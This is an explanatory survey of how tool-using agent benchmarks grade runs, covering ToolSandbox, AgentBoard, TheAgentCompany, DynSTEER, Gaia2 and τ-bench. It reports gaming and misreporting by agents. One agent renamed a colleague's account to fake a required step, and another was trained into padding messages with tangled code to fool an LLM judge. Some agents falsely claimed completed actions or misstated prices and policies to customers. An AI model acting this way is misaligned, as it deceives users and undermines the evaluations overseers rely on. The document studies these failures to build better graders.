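The benchmark has 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. Each run starts from the same records, and a simulated user supplies details when the agent asks. The grader then computes a hash, a short code based on the final database's contents, and compares it with the hash of the correct database. For the quiet-room task, an LLM judge also checks whether the agent told the guest that the room depends on availability.

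Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each task and sorted the failed runs by their main problem. On average, 77.5% of failures began with a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. In 12.1%, a write action succeeded but changed the wrong record, used the wrong value or had another wrong effect. The agent gave a poor or premature answer in 7.9% and never attempted the necessary change in 2.5%.

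The 12.1% are the runs most likely to wrongly pass a grader that only checks that calls are well formed and run without errors. Microsoft did not use such a grader on the runs, so the figure is not a measured error rate. A BFCL-style answer key would also catch many of these runs, because a wrong record or amount usually appears in the arguments.

Stronger models also make this mistake less often. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests with newer models. OpenAI's o3-pro failed about 81% of its runs, and 27.8% of those failures were wrong updates, which is roughly 22% of all its runs. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives less than 1%. Both models still failed often, mostly after tool errors. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs and passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks.

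ThinkingBox accepts any sequence of steps that leaves the right records, and Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the agent's tool calls. Microsoft acknowledges that tool calls matter when a task requires or prohibits a specific action, but in most cases treats them as supporting evidence. A grader that relies mainly on the final records can therefore pass a corrupt success.

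## Required and forbidden events: ToolSandbox

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday phone tasks from Apple researchers, lists the events that must happen and the events that must not, and specifies their order only where it matters. This approach checks more than the final records but doesn't require the agent to follow a full reference path. The benchmark has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools for jobs such as sending messages and setting reminders. A language model plays the user, so the agent can ask questions and get answers.

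### Milestones joined by arrows

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to text someone while the phone's cellular service is off. The scenario has four milestones, which are events that must occur for the run to earn full credit:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments.
3. The agent calls send_message with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
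4. The message database contains a message with the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The milestones form a directed acyclic graph. An arrow from one milestone to another means that the first must come before the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Here, arrows run from milestones 1 and 2 to milestone 3, and from milestone 3 to milestone 4. No arrow joins milestones 1 and 2, so the agent can turn on the service before or after it looks up the contact.

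### Scoring a run

The grader first scores how closely each moment in the run matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. A setting such as cellular service must match exactly. For a message, the score depends on the longest series of words its text shares with the expected text. The grader compares tool calls using a method similar to BFCL's syntax-tree check. When a milestone covers several fields, the grader takes the geometric mean of their scores (for two fields, the square root of their product), so the milestone scores 0 if any field does.

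The grader then matches moments to milestones. Of all the assignments whose order agrees with the arrows, it picks the one with the highest average similarity. Suppose the agent tries to send the text while the service is off, gets an error, turns the service on and tries again. The first attempt comes too early to count for milestone 3, so the grader uses the second, and the failed call doesn't lower the agent's score.

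The run's score is that highest average, unless a forbidden event occurred. Lu and colleagues call these events "minefields", and the grader looks for them the same way it looks for milestones. If anything in the run has a similarity above 0 to a minefield, the run scores 0.

A simpler scenario might have three milestones, in which the agent has to find the contact, turn on the service and leave the right message in the database. The agent does the first two perfectly and scores 1 on each. It sends the message to the right number, which scores 1, but rewords the text, which scores 0.16. The third milestone scores √(1 × 0.16) = 0.4, and the run scores (1 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.8. If the scenario also forbids deleting contacts and the agent deletes one, the run scores 0.

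Without a forbidden event, the average can be very lenient. If the agent had texted a stranger, the third milestone would have scored 0, but the run would still have scored 0.67.

The refund example has the same problem. Suppose the shop makes each of its five calls a milestone, with one arrow from check_eligibility to issue_refund. Run A, which follows the reference, and Run B, with its harmless detour, both score 1. Run C never checks eligibility and scores 4/5, or 0.8. Run D makes all five calls but issues the refund before checking eligibility. Because this order contradicts the arrow, the grader can count either the refund or the check, but not both, so Run D also scores 0.8. This ranking is better than F1's, which gave Run D a perfect score. But the agent also got 0.8 for rewording a text message, which is a much less serious fault than paying out money without a check.

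The shop can forbid issue_refund in a test where the order is ineligible, so that an agent that pays without checking first scores 0. It can't forbid the call in every test, because a refund is correct once the agent has checked that the order is eligible.

ToolSandbox mainly uses forbidden events in scenarios where the agent lacks a tool it needs and should recognize that it can't do the task. In one scenario, the agent can't find out the current time. GPT-4 made up a timestamp, passed it to a tool that calculates the difference between two times, and scored 0.

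An agent can also avoid every forbidden event by doing nothing. Mistral 7B, a small model that often failed to call tools at all, averaged 76.8 out of 100 on these impossible tasks. GPT-4o averaged only 42.0 on them, although its overall score of 73.0 was the best in the 2024 results. (The best open model scored 31.4 overall, and all these models are long out of date.) Lu and colleagues treat the weak models' high scores as a side effect rather than a sign of ability. Scores on impossible tasks mean little unless the same agent also does well on similar tasks that are possible.

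### Which paths the graph accepts

The agent can take steps in any order that the graph's arrows allow, make extra calls, ask the user questions and recover from errors. Wasted steps don't lower the score, but ToolSandbox reports the number of turns separately. For most write actions, the grader checks the effect on a database, so it doesn't matter which calls produced that effect.

Read actions have no such effect, so their milestones usually name a particular tool. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a milestone that requires the agent to call the weather lookup for the current location when a user asks for the temperature "here right now". This is as reasonable as requiring a web search in Google's weather test.

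Other milestones are harder to defend. In the texting scenario, an agent might find the right phone number in an old message and never search the contacts. It would send the same text to the same person, but it would miss one of the four milestones and score 0.75. Lu and colleagues also intend to let agents do conversions and calculations without the provided tools, yet their milestones include 56 for the unit-conversion tool and 32 for a tool that calculates distances. An agent that correctly worked out the answer by itself would miss these milestones.

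Apple limited this problem by designing the tools along with the tests. Each domain, such as contacts or weather, has one general search tool meant to handle all lookups. A company that tests an agent on its existing software can't assume the software has such a tool. Gaia2 avoids the problem by putting only write actions in its graph.

Unlike a plain list of required calls, milestones for read actions can catch an agent that makes a lookup and then ignores the result. ToolSandbox can take the result of one milestone, such as the phone number from the contact search, and require it as an argument in a later call.

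Defining these events takes careful work by people who know the tools. For ToolSandbox, one expert wrote the scenarios and another played the agent to check that each task and its milestones made sense. The team then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models. Lu and colleagues say this effort limits how far the benchmark can grow.

### Partial credit in AgentBoard and TheAgentCompany

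Milestones also show how far a failed run got. In one ToolSandbox run, GPT-4o used most of its turns changing phone settings and ran out of turns before it finished the task. It missed the final milestone, but the earlier ones showed that it had fixed the settings and requested the current location. Two other benchmarks from 2024 give partial credit by different rules.

*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits tasks into subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent has to open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. The progress rate is the highest share of subgoals the agent has reached so far. Opening the fridge raises the rate from 0 to 0.25, and it never falls, even if the agent later undoes its work. For some tasks without subgoals, *AgentBoard* instead measures how closely the current state resembles the goal. If the goal has two conditions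 and one is met, the progress rate is 0.5.

This rule works only if each task has a single valid set of subgoals, though the agent can take detours between them. Ma and colleagues rewrote tasks that had more than one set. For example, an agent that could have vaporized a liquid with either a stove or a blast furnace is now told to use the stove. They changed 36 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. That is 40% of the ScienceWorld tasks they used, but less than 5% of AgentBoard. The rewritten tasks no longer test whether the agent can choose a method.

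To check the progress rate, four of the researchers rated 60 runs on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 on every task, although the raters belonged to the team that had designed the measure. The progress rate also showed differences between weak models that rarely finished a task. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B completed only 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. GPT-4 led at the time, with 47.9% of tasks completed and a progress rate of 70.0%.

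Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 tasks, in which language models play the agent's colleagues. Each task has checkpoints worth different numbers of points. The score is half the share of points earned, plus another 0.5 if the agent passed every checkpoint:

Score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the run is complete, otherwise 0)

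In one example, an agent has to move unfinished work to the next planning period, notify the people responsible, measure how much of the code the tests cover, and write and revise a report. It does the first two jobs, downloads the code but fails to measure the coverage, and never writes the report. It earns 4 of 8 points and scores 0.25.

The three rules can give very different scores to the same run. The table assumes a task with eight equally weighted steps.

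| Run | ToolSandbox | AgentBoard | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes 4 steps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Completes 7 steps | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Completes all 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Completes all 8 but triggers a forbidden event | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bonus for complete runs keeps an agent from getting a high score by nearly finishing many tasks. It also magnifies grading errors. In one task, the agent must open the analytics page of a project-management tool, collect some figures and share a summary. Opening the page is worth one point of five. If the grader wrongly withholds that point, the score falls from 1 to 0.4. Xu and colleagues therefore restore full credit when the agent's final work is sound and the grader misjudged a step.

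That correction requires knowing whether the grader misjudged the step or the agent skipped it. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) also lets the grader abstain on a checklist item when the saved trajectory doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

Some of TheAgentCompany's checkpoints cover procedure as well as results. A tax-form task gives five points for correct answers and three for asking the finance director, David Wong, about two ambiguous questions. An agent that guessed both answers correctly without asking would score only 0.31. The requirement is fair because the task instructions include contacting him.

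On another task, an agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to that person's name. This is an early case of an agent faking a required step, and Xu and colleagues describe it as a fake shortcut around the hard part of the task. They don't report how the run scored, but a checkpoint that required only a message to a user with the right name could have passed it. A forbidden event could have caught it, if someone had thought to forbid changes to other people's accounts.

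The best agent in Xu and colleagues' results, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Newer models have since overtaken it. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) later built on the same simulated company to test agents with a much larger set of tools.

### Generating the graph and grading by stage

Writing milestone graphs by hand is slow, so *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) uses a language model to write them. The system gives the model the task, the list of tools and some information about the starting state, and asks for about six candidate graphs. Code discards any graph that names a nonexistent tool, contains a circular order or uses a result before it is available. The system then keeps the milestones and arrows that appear in a majority of the remaining graphs. For example, if some graphs search for a contact by name and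 others find the number another way, neither method is required unless a majority of the graphs include it.

Because one model writes all the candidates, the vote will make an optional step required if every candidate leaves out the same valid route. Shi and colleagues compared the generated graphs with experts' graphs for ToolSandbox. Of the tool calls that the generated graphs required, 84% also appeared in the experts' graphs. The generated graphs missed about a quarter of the experts' forbidden events.

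DynSTEER also grades the run in stages. A stage ends when the agent reaches a milestone, and it starts at the latest earlier milestone that every route there must pass through. The stage therefore includes the failed attempts and side steps in between. DynSTEER scores aspects such as progress, safety, efficiency and recovery from errors. Plain code does the first check, and an LLM judge reviews the aspects that look weak or uncertain. The system signals a stop if the agent triggers a forbidden event, if its work quality stays too low, or if it makes no progress for 16 observations in a row.

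Shi and colleagues used both DynSTEER and ToolSandbox's own rule to grade recorded runs of four models across 509 ToolSandbox scenarios. The models' average scores ranged from 73.6 to 78.8 under ToolSandbox's rule and from 65.0 to 73.4 under DynSTEER. The paper's main result is an 85% gain in "discriminability", from 0.0270 to 0.0500. This measure is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than one point.

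A higher value means the scores are further apart, which is useful only if the better runs get the higher scores. A grader that took off points for harmless mistakes could also spread the scores. DynSTEER did keep the order of five of the six pairs of models. The pair that switched, Qwen3-Max and Qwen-Plus, was only 0.06 points apart under ToolSandbox's rule.

Most of the extra spread seems to come from stopping runs early. On a sample of 100 scenarios, discriminability was 0.0228 with ToolSandbox's rule and 0.0528 with DynSTEER, but DynSTEER's score fell to 0.0286 when Shi and colleagues turned off early stopping. Forbidden events caused 58% of the stops on ToolSandbox, so the result depends heavily on a list of forbidden events that a language model wrote. Early stopping would also have saved an estimated 17.74% of the agents' steps, based on replaying finished runs rather than interrupting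 live ones.

The two graders scored one of those runs very differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to set a reminder for a given date and time. It made four faulty calls, including one to an irrelevant calendar tool, before it found the right tool and set the reminder. ToolSandbox gave the run a perfect score. DynSTEER scored one stage at 0.897 and the next at 0.272, which was low enough to trigger a stop. A developer who pays for every call may prefer the lower score, but the user got the reminder, so the stop looks like a false alarm if the benchmark is meant to measure whether agents can do the task.

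## Matching only the actions that change something: Gaia2

Read actions cause much of the trouble with reference paths, because an agent can usually find the same fact in several ways. Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta released in September 2025, does not grade them. The agent may search and read freely, and the grader compares only its write actions with a short list of those the task requires.

*ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gaia2 and the simulation software it runs on, Agents Research Environments (ARE). Gaia2 simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools for jobs such as sending email, shopping and ordering cabs. People wrote 800 of its 1,120 scenarios. The other 320 are altered copies of existing ones, for example with tools that fail at random. The simulated clock keeps running while the agent thinks, so a friend's reply can arrive halfway through a task.

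Sending the user a message counts as a write action, so the same rule covers questions that only require looking something up. The agent can read whatever it needs, and only the message with the answer is graded. In Arize's *Meta AI Researcher Explains ARE and Gaia2*, Grégoire Mialon, one of the researchers, says that grading only write actions also helps with safety and makes the grader harder to game.

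### The matching procedure

For each scenario, annotators write down the smallest set of write actions that completes the task. Arrows show which actions depend on others, much as they do between ToolSandbox's milestones. The grader, called the ARE Verifier, then takes the agent's write actions from the log and works through these steps:

1. **Counts.** The agent must have called each write tool exactly as often as the reference does. If the reference sends one email and the agent sent two, the run fails at once. Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, the documentation for the released code, lists one exception: by default, the agent may send the user one extra message.
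2. **Sorting.** The verifier sorts the reference actions so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
3. **Pairing.** For each reference action in turn, it looks for an agent action that used the same tool and that it has not already paired.
4. **Exact arguments.** Code compares the arguments that have only one right value, such as the ID of the email that the agent is answering.
5. **Flexible arguments.** An LLM judge compares free text, such as the body of a message. It sees the user's request and follows guidelines for that tool, which for emails include checking the signature.
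6. **Causality.** Every action that the reference action depends on must already have a partner earlier in the run.
7. **Timing.** If the reference sets a delay, the agent's action must fall within a time window.
8. **Completeness.** The run passes if every reference action has found a partner, and otherwise it fails.

The first and last steps together rule out unlisted write actions, except for the extra message to the user. An agent that deletes a contact without being asked fails the count, so the annotators don't have to foresee and forbid the deletion, as they would have to in ToolSandbox.

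The rule gives no partial credit. One scenario needs nine write actions, and an agent that gets eight right scores the same as an agent that does nothing. The verifier does record why a run failed, for example because the counts differed or an action came too early.

The time window needs an example. In one scenario, the agent has to message the colleagues whom the user is meeting that day, ask who will order the cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The verifier measures the delay from the agent's own messages, so a slow start doesn't count against the cab order. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA2*, give a window that runs from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late. The order must therefore come between 175 and 205 seconds after the messages. (The default in the released code allows 10 seconds early.)

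Because the clock runs while the model thinks, the window also tests speed. With its reasoning set to high, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best overall score in the paper, 42.1%, but it passed none of the timed scenarios. When the researchers counted every action as taking one second, it passed 34.4% of them. The zero is fair as a measure of the whole product, since a cab that comes too late fails the user, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can choose the right actions. The models in the paper are now out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026) tests agents on 128 Gaia2 scenarios with ARE's own validation.

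### Forwarding a password

Andrews and colleagues illustrate the platform with a two-turn scenario. In the first turn, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother. The agent looks through the messages, then makes two write actions, messaging the mother in the Chats app and telling the user that it has asked. The verifier then checks these two actions, and the second turn begins only if they pass. This saves computing time and keeps the story coherent, since the mother should not answer a request that the agent never sent.

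In the second turn, the user asks the agent to pass the password to the user's father as soon as it arrives. The agent starts looking in Chats, where it had asked for the password, but the mother replies by email. A notification appears, and the agent opens the email, forwards the password and reports back. The wasted search in Chats has no effect on the grade.

Suppose that the reference for this turn sends the father one message in Chats and then one message to the user. The verifier's rules would give these verdicts:

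| What the agent does in the second turn | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches three apps before it finds the password | Pass | Read actions don't count |
| Reads the father's unrelated messages on the way | Pass | Read actions don't count |
| Sends the father a friendly note, then the password in a second message | Fail | Two messages instead of one |
| Sends the wrong password, then a correction | Fail | Two messages instead of one |
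| Sends the password through the Messages app | Fail | Wrong tool |
| Tells the user it is done before it writes to the father | Fail | Wrong order |
| Gets one character of the password wrong | Uncertain | Depends on the LLM judge |

The password in the last row has only one correct value, but the verifier uses the LLM judge instead of an exact comparison because the password is part of a message's text. A developer who needs certainty can use the scripted grader in the released code, which calls no language model and can require a message to contain particular words.

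### Testing the verifier on 450 runs

The researchers first tested the verifier on altered reference solutions. They knew whether each change kept the solution valid, and checked that the verifier's verdict matched. These tests catch only the mistakes that someone has thought of, so the researchers also took 450 runs by agents based on various models and labeled each by hand with the correct verdict.

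For comparison, an LLM judge working alone graded the same 450 runs. For each run, it saw all the agent's actions and the grading criteria together and decided whether the run passed. In the table, precision is the share of passed runs that deserved to pass, and recall is the share of deserving runs that passed.

| Grader | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE Verifier with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
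| ARE Verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ARE Verifier with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B judging alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A rough calculation from these rates suggests that about 140 of the 450 runs should have passed. The verifier with Llama wrongly failed about seven of those and wrongly passed one or two of the other 310. The judge alone wrongly passed about 100 of those 310.

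Under the judge's instructions, which are part of Meta's documentation, the agent and the reference should call each tool the same number of times, and the order of the calls should respect the dependencies. Even with these rules, the judge accepted about a third of the faulty runs. Code can count calls and check dependencies without error, which leaves the language model with small questions, such as whether two messages mean the same thing. Llama 3.3 70B can answer those well, even though it is a weak agent that passes only 4.4% of Gaia2 scenarios itself.

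Gemini and Claude did slightly worse than Llama inside the verifier, probably because the researchers had tuned the prompts for Llama and used them unchanged for the other two. Meta recommends keeping Llama as the judge so that results stay comparable. The researchers tested only Llama as a judge on its own, so the experiment doesn't show whether a current model would be as lenient in that role.

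The 0.98 figure shows that the verifier applies its rules accurately, but it doesn't measure how many useful runs those rules reject. The labels record the verdict that the verifier was supposed to reach. If the labelers followed its rules and marked a run as a failure because the agent used Messages instead of Chats, the verifier's rejection counted as correct, even if the father got his password.

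### An agent that learned to confuse the judge

Meta's researchers also used an early version of the verifier to train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior passes. In the lookup scenarios, the agent learned to fill its message to the user with increasingly complex code, which led the LLM judge to pass messages that contained no answer.

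In the published example, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It noted in its reasoning that it could now count the events. It then sent a message that began like an answer but turned into a long tangle of nested conditions and never named a contact, and the judge accepted it.

It makes sense that this happened in lookup scenarios, which have only one graded action. The agent passes the check on the number of actions by sending one message, and it has no earlier action to put in the wrong order. Nearly the whole grade depends on a language model's single comparison of free text. In the password scenario, the agent also has to send something to the right person, which code can check. An agent could still game the message to the user, though Mialon may be right that ignoring read actions makes the grader harder to game, since an agent can't raise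 its score by adding searches that look diligent.

The researchers responded by having the LLM judge also check, on every task, whether the agent's message is reasonable in itself. In the released code, this check receives the agent's message and the user's request but not the reference answer, so it serves to catch nonsense, and the original comparison still determines whether the answer is correct. Andrews and colleagues report that the new check stopped the exploit in later training and prevented further reward hacking. They give no rates from before or after the change, and the new check also relies on a language model, so a more readable trick might still get past both checks.

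Plain code could replace the judge for some of these questions. If the answer is a city, the grader could require the message to contain the city's name. But an agent could pass that check by listing many cities, so the grader would also need to limit what else the message may contain.

### One right set of write actions

The verifier assumes that each scenario has only one correct set of write actions. To make this true, Meta has one annotator write the request and the reference solution. Two others each solve the task without seeing anyone else's solution, and a fourth checks that all three solutions agree. The researchers then look at how often models pass each scenario, because one that no model passes may contain a mistake. They found several broken scenarios this way.

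This is much better protection than a reference path written by one person, though annotators who all use the phone the same way could still miss a route that an agent finds. It also makes the requests more explicit than most people's would be. In the ambiguity scenarios, the request has to tell the agent to report any problem. For example, a user who wants daily yoga sessions adds that the agent should ask about conflicts. Such a scenario tests whether an agent notices a conflict when told to look for one, but not whether it would have thought to ask.

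The assumption often fails outside a purpose-built benchmark. The request "Transfer it to my father" doesn't specify an app, and a text, a chat message or an email could all be acceptable.

The equal-count rule also causes false alarms. It fails an agent that splits one message into two short ones, though neither the sender nor the reader would usually care. It also fails any agent that makes a mistake and repairs it, but the researchers intend this. They want to distinguish an agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then moves it from one that gets it right the first time, which a comparison of final states can't do. In a conference talk in April 2026, Froger and colleagues gave rejecting "destroy and repair" behavior as a reason to grade actions.

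The verifier fails an agent that takes a wrong action, even if the agent then corrects it. Whether that is right depends on the action. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, a second email can't undo the harm, and a final-state check might miss it if it looked only at the father's inbox. But creating a private calendar entry an hour too early and fixing it a moment later harms nobody. The verifier could treat these cases differently if the reference marked which actions the agent may correct, just as the released code already makes an exception for messages to the user.

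### What free reading leaves out

Some evidence supports leaving read actions ungraded. Froger and colleagues found that models that made more tool calls tended to score higher, and that strong models read much more before their first write action. A grader that took off points for extra lookups would have penalized behavior associated with higher scores. Gaia2 also limits reading already, because a run ends after 200 steps and every lookup uses simulated time.

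The researchers report cost and time beside the score, which seems better than combining them into a pass or fail, since users differ in what they would pay for speed. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 with its reasoning set to low scored almost the same overall, 34.8% and 34.6%, but Claude cost about three times as much per scenario and was much faster.

Privacy is harder to handle. The agent that read the father's unrelated messages passed, and it would have passed even if it had opened every email on the phone. ARE can prevent some of this by withholding sensitive tools, but an agent that needs the inbox to find one password can still read everything else in it.

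Ignoring read actions also means ignoring any check the agent has to make before it acts. In the refund example, the reference would contain only the $60 payment and the reply to the customer. The grader would correctly pass Run B, which takes a harmless detour, and fail an agent that pays twice. But it would also pass Run C, which never checks eligibility, and Run D, which checks only after paying.

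The shop could fix this within ARE, because developers label each tool as read or write themselves. If it labeled check_eligibility as a write action and drew an arrow from it to issue_refund, Run C would fail on count and Run D on order, while Run B would still pass. Labeling lookup_order the same way would catch an agent that opened another customer's order. But the equal-count rule would then apply to these tools too, so an agent that checked eligibility twice, or mistyped the order number and tried again, would fail even if it followed the shop's rules.

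## Correct database, broken procedure: τ-bench

Gaia2 fails an agent that makes a wrong booking and then repairs it, but τ-bench passes that agent because its grader checks only the final state of the records. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 and has revised it twice since.

### A goal state instead of a path

In each task, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop who wants, for example, a different flight. The agent talks with the customer, calls functions that read or change a database, and must follow the company's written policy. The designers wrote a set of correct actions for every task, but the grader uses them only to work out the goal state, which is what the database should contain at the end. The grader checks that the final database matches the goal state and that the agent's messages contain any facts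 the task requires. A run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, the agent can look things up in any way, because read actions don't change the database, and it can make its write actions in any order that produces the same records. All four runs in the refund example therefore pass, including Run C, which never checks eligibility, and Run D, which checks only after paying.

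The database comparison also makes it hard for an agent to pass by falsely claiming success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench by eight families of models. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action that had not happened. A grader that relied on the last message would have passed those runs.

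### What τ²-bench and τ³-bench changed

τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer can also act, so the agent has to guide someone else through part of the work. It also widened the grading. According to *τ²-Bench* (2025), a task can use any of five criteria:

- **Database.** The final database matches the goal state, as before.
- **Communicated information.** The agent's messages contain the required facts, as before.
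- **Status assertions.** Code checks one condition in the final state, such as whether a service is connected.
- **Natural-language assertions.** A sentence describes something that must be true of the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem.
- **Action matching.** Every call in the written solution appears somewhere in the run.

Action matching works much like Google's any-order match, so it would catch Run C but not Run D. The designers choose the criteria for each task. The telecom tasks use only assertion functions, so a run can pass regardless of the steps the agent took.

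τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with spoken conversations and a banking domain. In the banking tasks, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents before it acts. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) define success there as "verifiable, policy-compliant state changes", which still describes the final records. In an example from Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, an agent handling a disputed payment has three changes to make in a fixed sequence: freezing the customer's card, opening a dispute and granting a temporary credit. A comparison of final databases can enforce that sequence only if the tools refuse to run out of turn or the records show what came first. Sierra also corrected tasks in the older domains, where outside reviewers had found wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions.

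### Passing every time

A customer-service agent that handles a request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday is not much use, so τ-bench repeats each task and reports pass^k, the probability that an agent passes a task in all of k attempts. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which rises with k while pass^k falls.) If an agent attempts a task n times and passes c times, the estimate for that task is

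C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of this fraction over all tasks. An agent that passes four of five attempts has an estimated pass^2 of 6/10 on that task. With exactly four attempts, pass^4 is simply the share of tasks that the agent passed all four times.

Agents with the same success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent that passes 75% of its runs has a pass^4 of 32% if it has a 75% chance on every task, but 75% if it always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest. A high success rate with a low pass^4 means that the agent often fails tasks it can do.

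### Credit for doing nothing

Many airline tasks test whether the agent refuses a request that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The goal state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent can reach it without understanding the policy or even reading the request.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an agent that returned only empty responses. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. On the retail tasks, where fewer requests call for a refusal, the empty agent scored 6%. An agent that spammed the customer with text scored slightly higher, at 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. The check for required facts searches the messages for certain strings, so an agent that sends a lot of text is more likely to pass than one that sends none.

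ToolSandbox's impossible tasks have the same weakness. A refusal should earn credit only if the agent looked up the relevant booking and gave the customer the right reason. A grader can check both in the trajectory.

### Reading the runs that passed

An agent that does nothing can pass, and so can one that does its work badly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), of the travel-technology company Amadeus, measured how often bad work passes. They had an LLM judge read τ-bench runs and make four consistency checks, each comparing two parts of the record.

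| Check | What the judge compares | A failure from the airline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness (I_df) | Tool results with what the agent tells the customer | The flight leaves at 11 p.m. and the agent says 5 p.m. |
| Policy faithfulness (I_pf) | The written policy with what the agent says about it | The agent invents a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Policy compliance (I_pc) | The written policy with what the agent does or decides | The agent offers a $100 certificate to an ineligible customer |
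| Execution consistency (I_ec) | What the agent says it is doing with its tool calls | The customer agrees to a transfer and the agent never makes it |

Two more checks cover how the agent treats the customer. Intent adherence (I_intent) asks whether it respected the customer's stated wishes, and question fulfillment (I_qf) asks whether it answered every direct question or explained why not. All six results are 1 or 0, and so is U, the benchmark's own verdict. Cao and colleagues multiply them:

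U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

A run earns gated success, U′ = 1, only if it passes τ-bench and all six checks. A run that passes τ-bench but fails any check is a corrupt success. The judge also rated tone and whether the agent protected personal data and dealt with the right account, but every model scored perfectly on these, so they are not part of the gate.

The agents were OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral's Mistral-Large-3, all since superseded by newer models. Each attempted every airline and retail task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 was also the judge, and was given the policy, the task's answer key and the whole conversation. The corrupt shares below are derived from the success rates.

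| Domain and model | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
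| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary success but fell behind it once the gate applied. GPT-5 kept its lead, but its retail pass^4 dropped from 0.58 to 0.24.

The airline scores look weak even before the gate. An agent that does nothing does so every time, so on Zhu and colleagues' figures its pass^4 would be 0.38, above the ungated scores of both Kimi and Mistral. (The comparison is rough, because the two teams may have used different versions of the tasks.)

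Some of the corrupt successes would have cost a real customer money. In one, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade to economy would cost an extra $69. The customer agreed, and Mistral charged $209. It had not looked up the economy fare and had understated the original price. The final database was correct, since the customer did want the upgrade and $209 was the true difference. The task did not require the agent to report any facts, so the check on communicated information passed automatically.

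GPT-5 passed a run in which a customer falsely said she was a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The grader checked only that the agent looked up her profile and left the database unchanged. The agent looked up the profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then described her as a Gold member in its handover note to a human colleague. Requiring the lookup did not prevent this mistake, because the agent ignored the result.

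In another run, a customer asked Kimi to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. The agent opened three of his five bookings, chose one from Newark to Orlando, and transferred him to a human about that trip. It never found the right booking, but the run passed because the policy did not allow the cancellation and the database was supposed to stay unchanged.

### Checking the judge

GPT-5 graded its own runs as well as those of the other two models. If it graded its own too leniently, its true rate of corrupt success is above 27%, and its lead over the other models is smaller than reported. That leniency would not affect the reversal between Kimi and Mistral.

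A more serious worry is that errors accumulate across the six gates. If each gate wrongly failed 5% of clean runs, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of clean runs would fail at least one gate, and GPT-5's 27% could be almost entirely false alarms.

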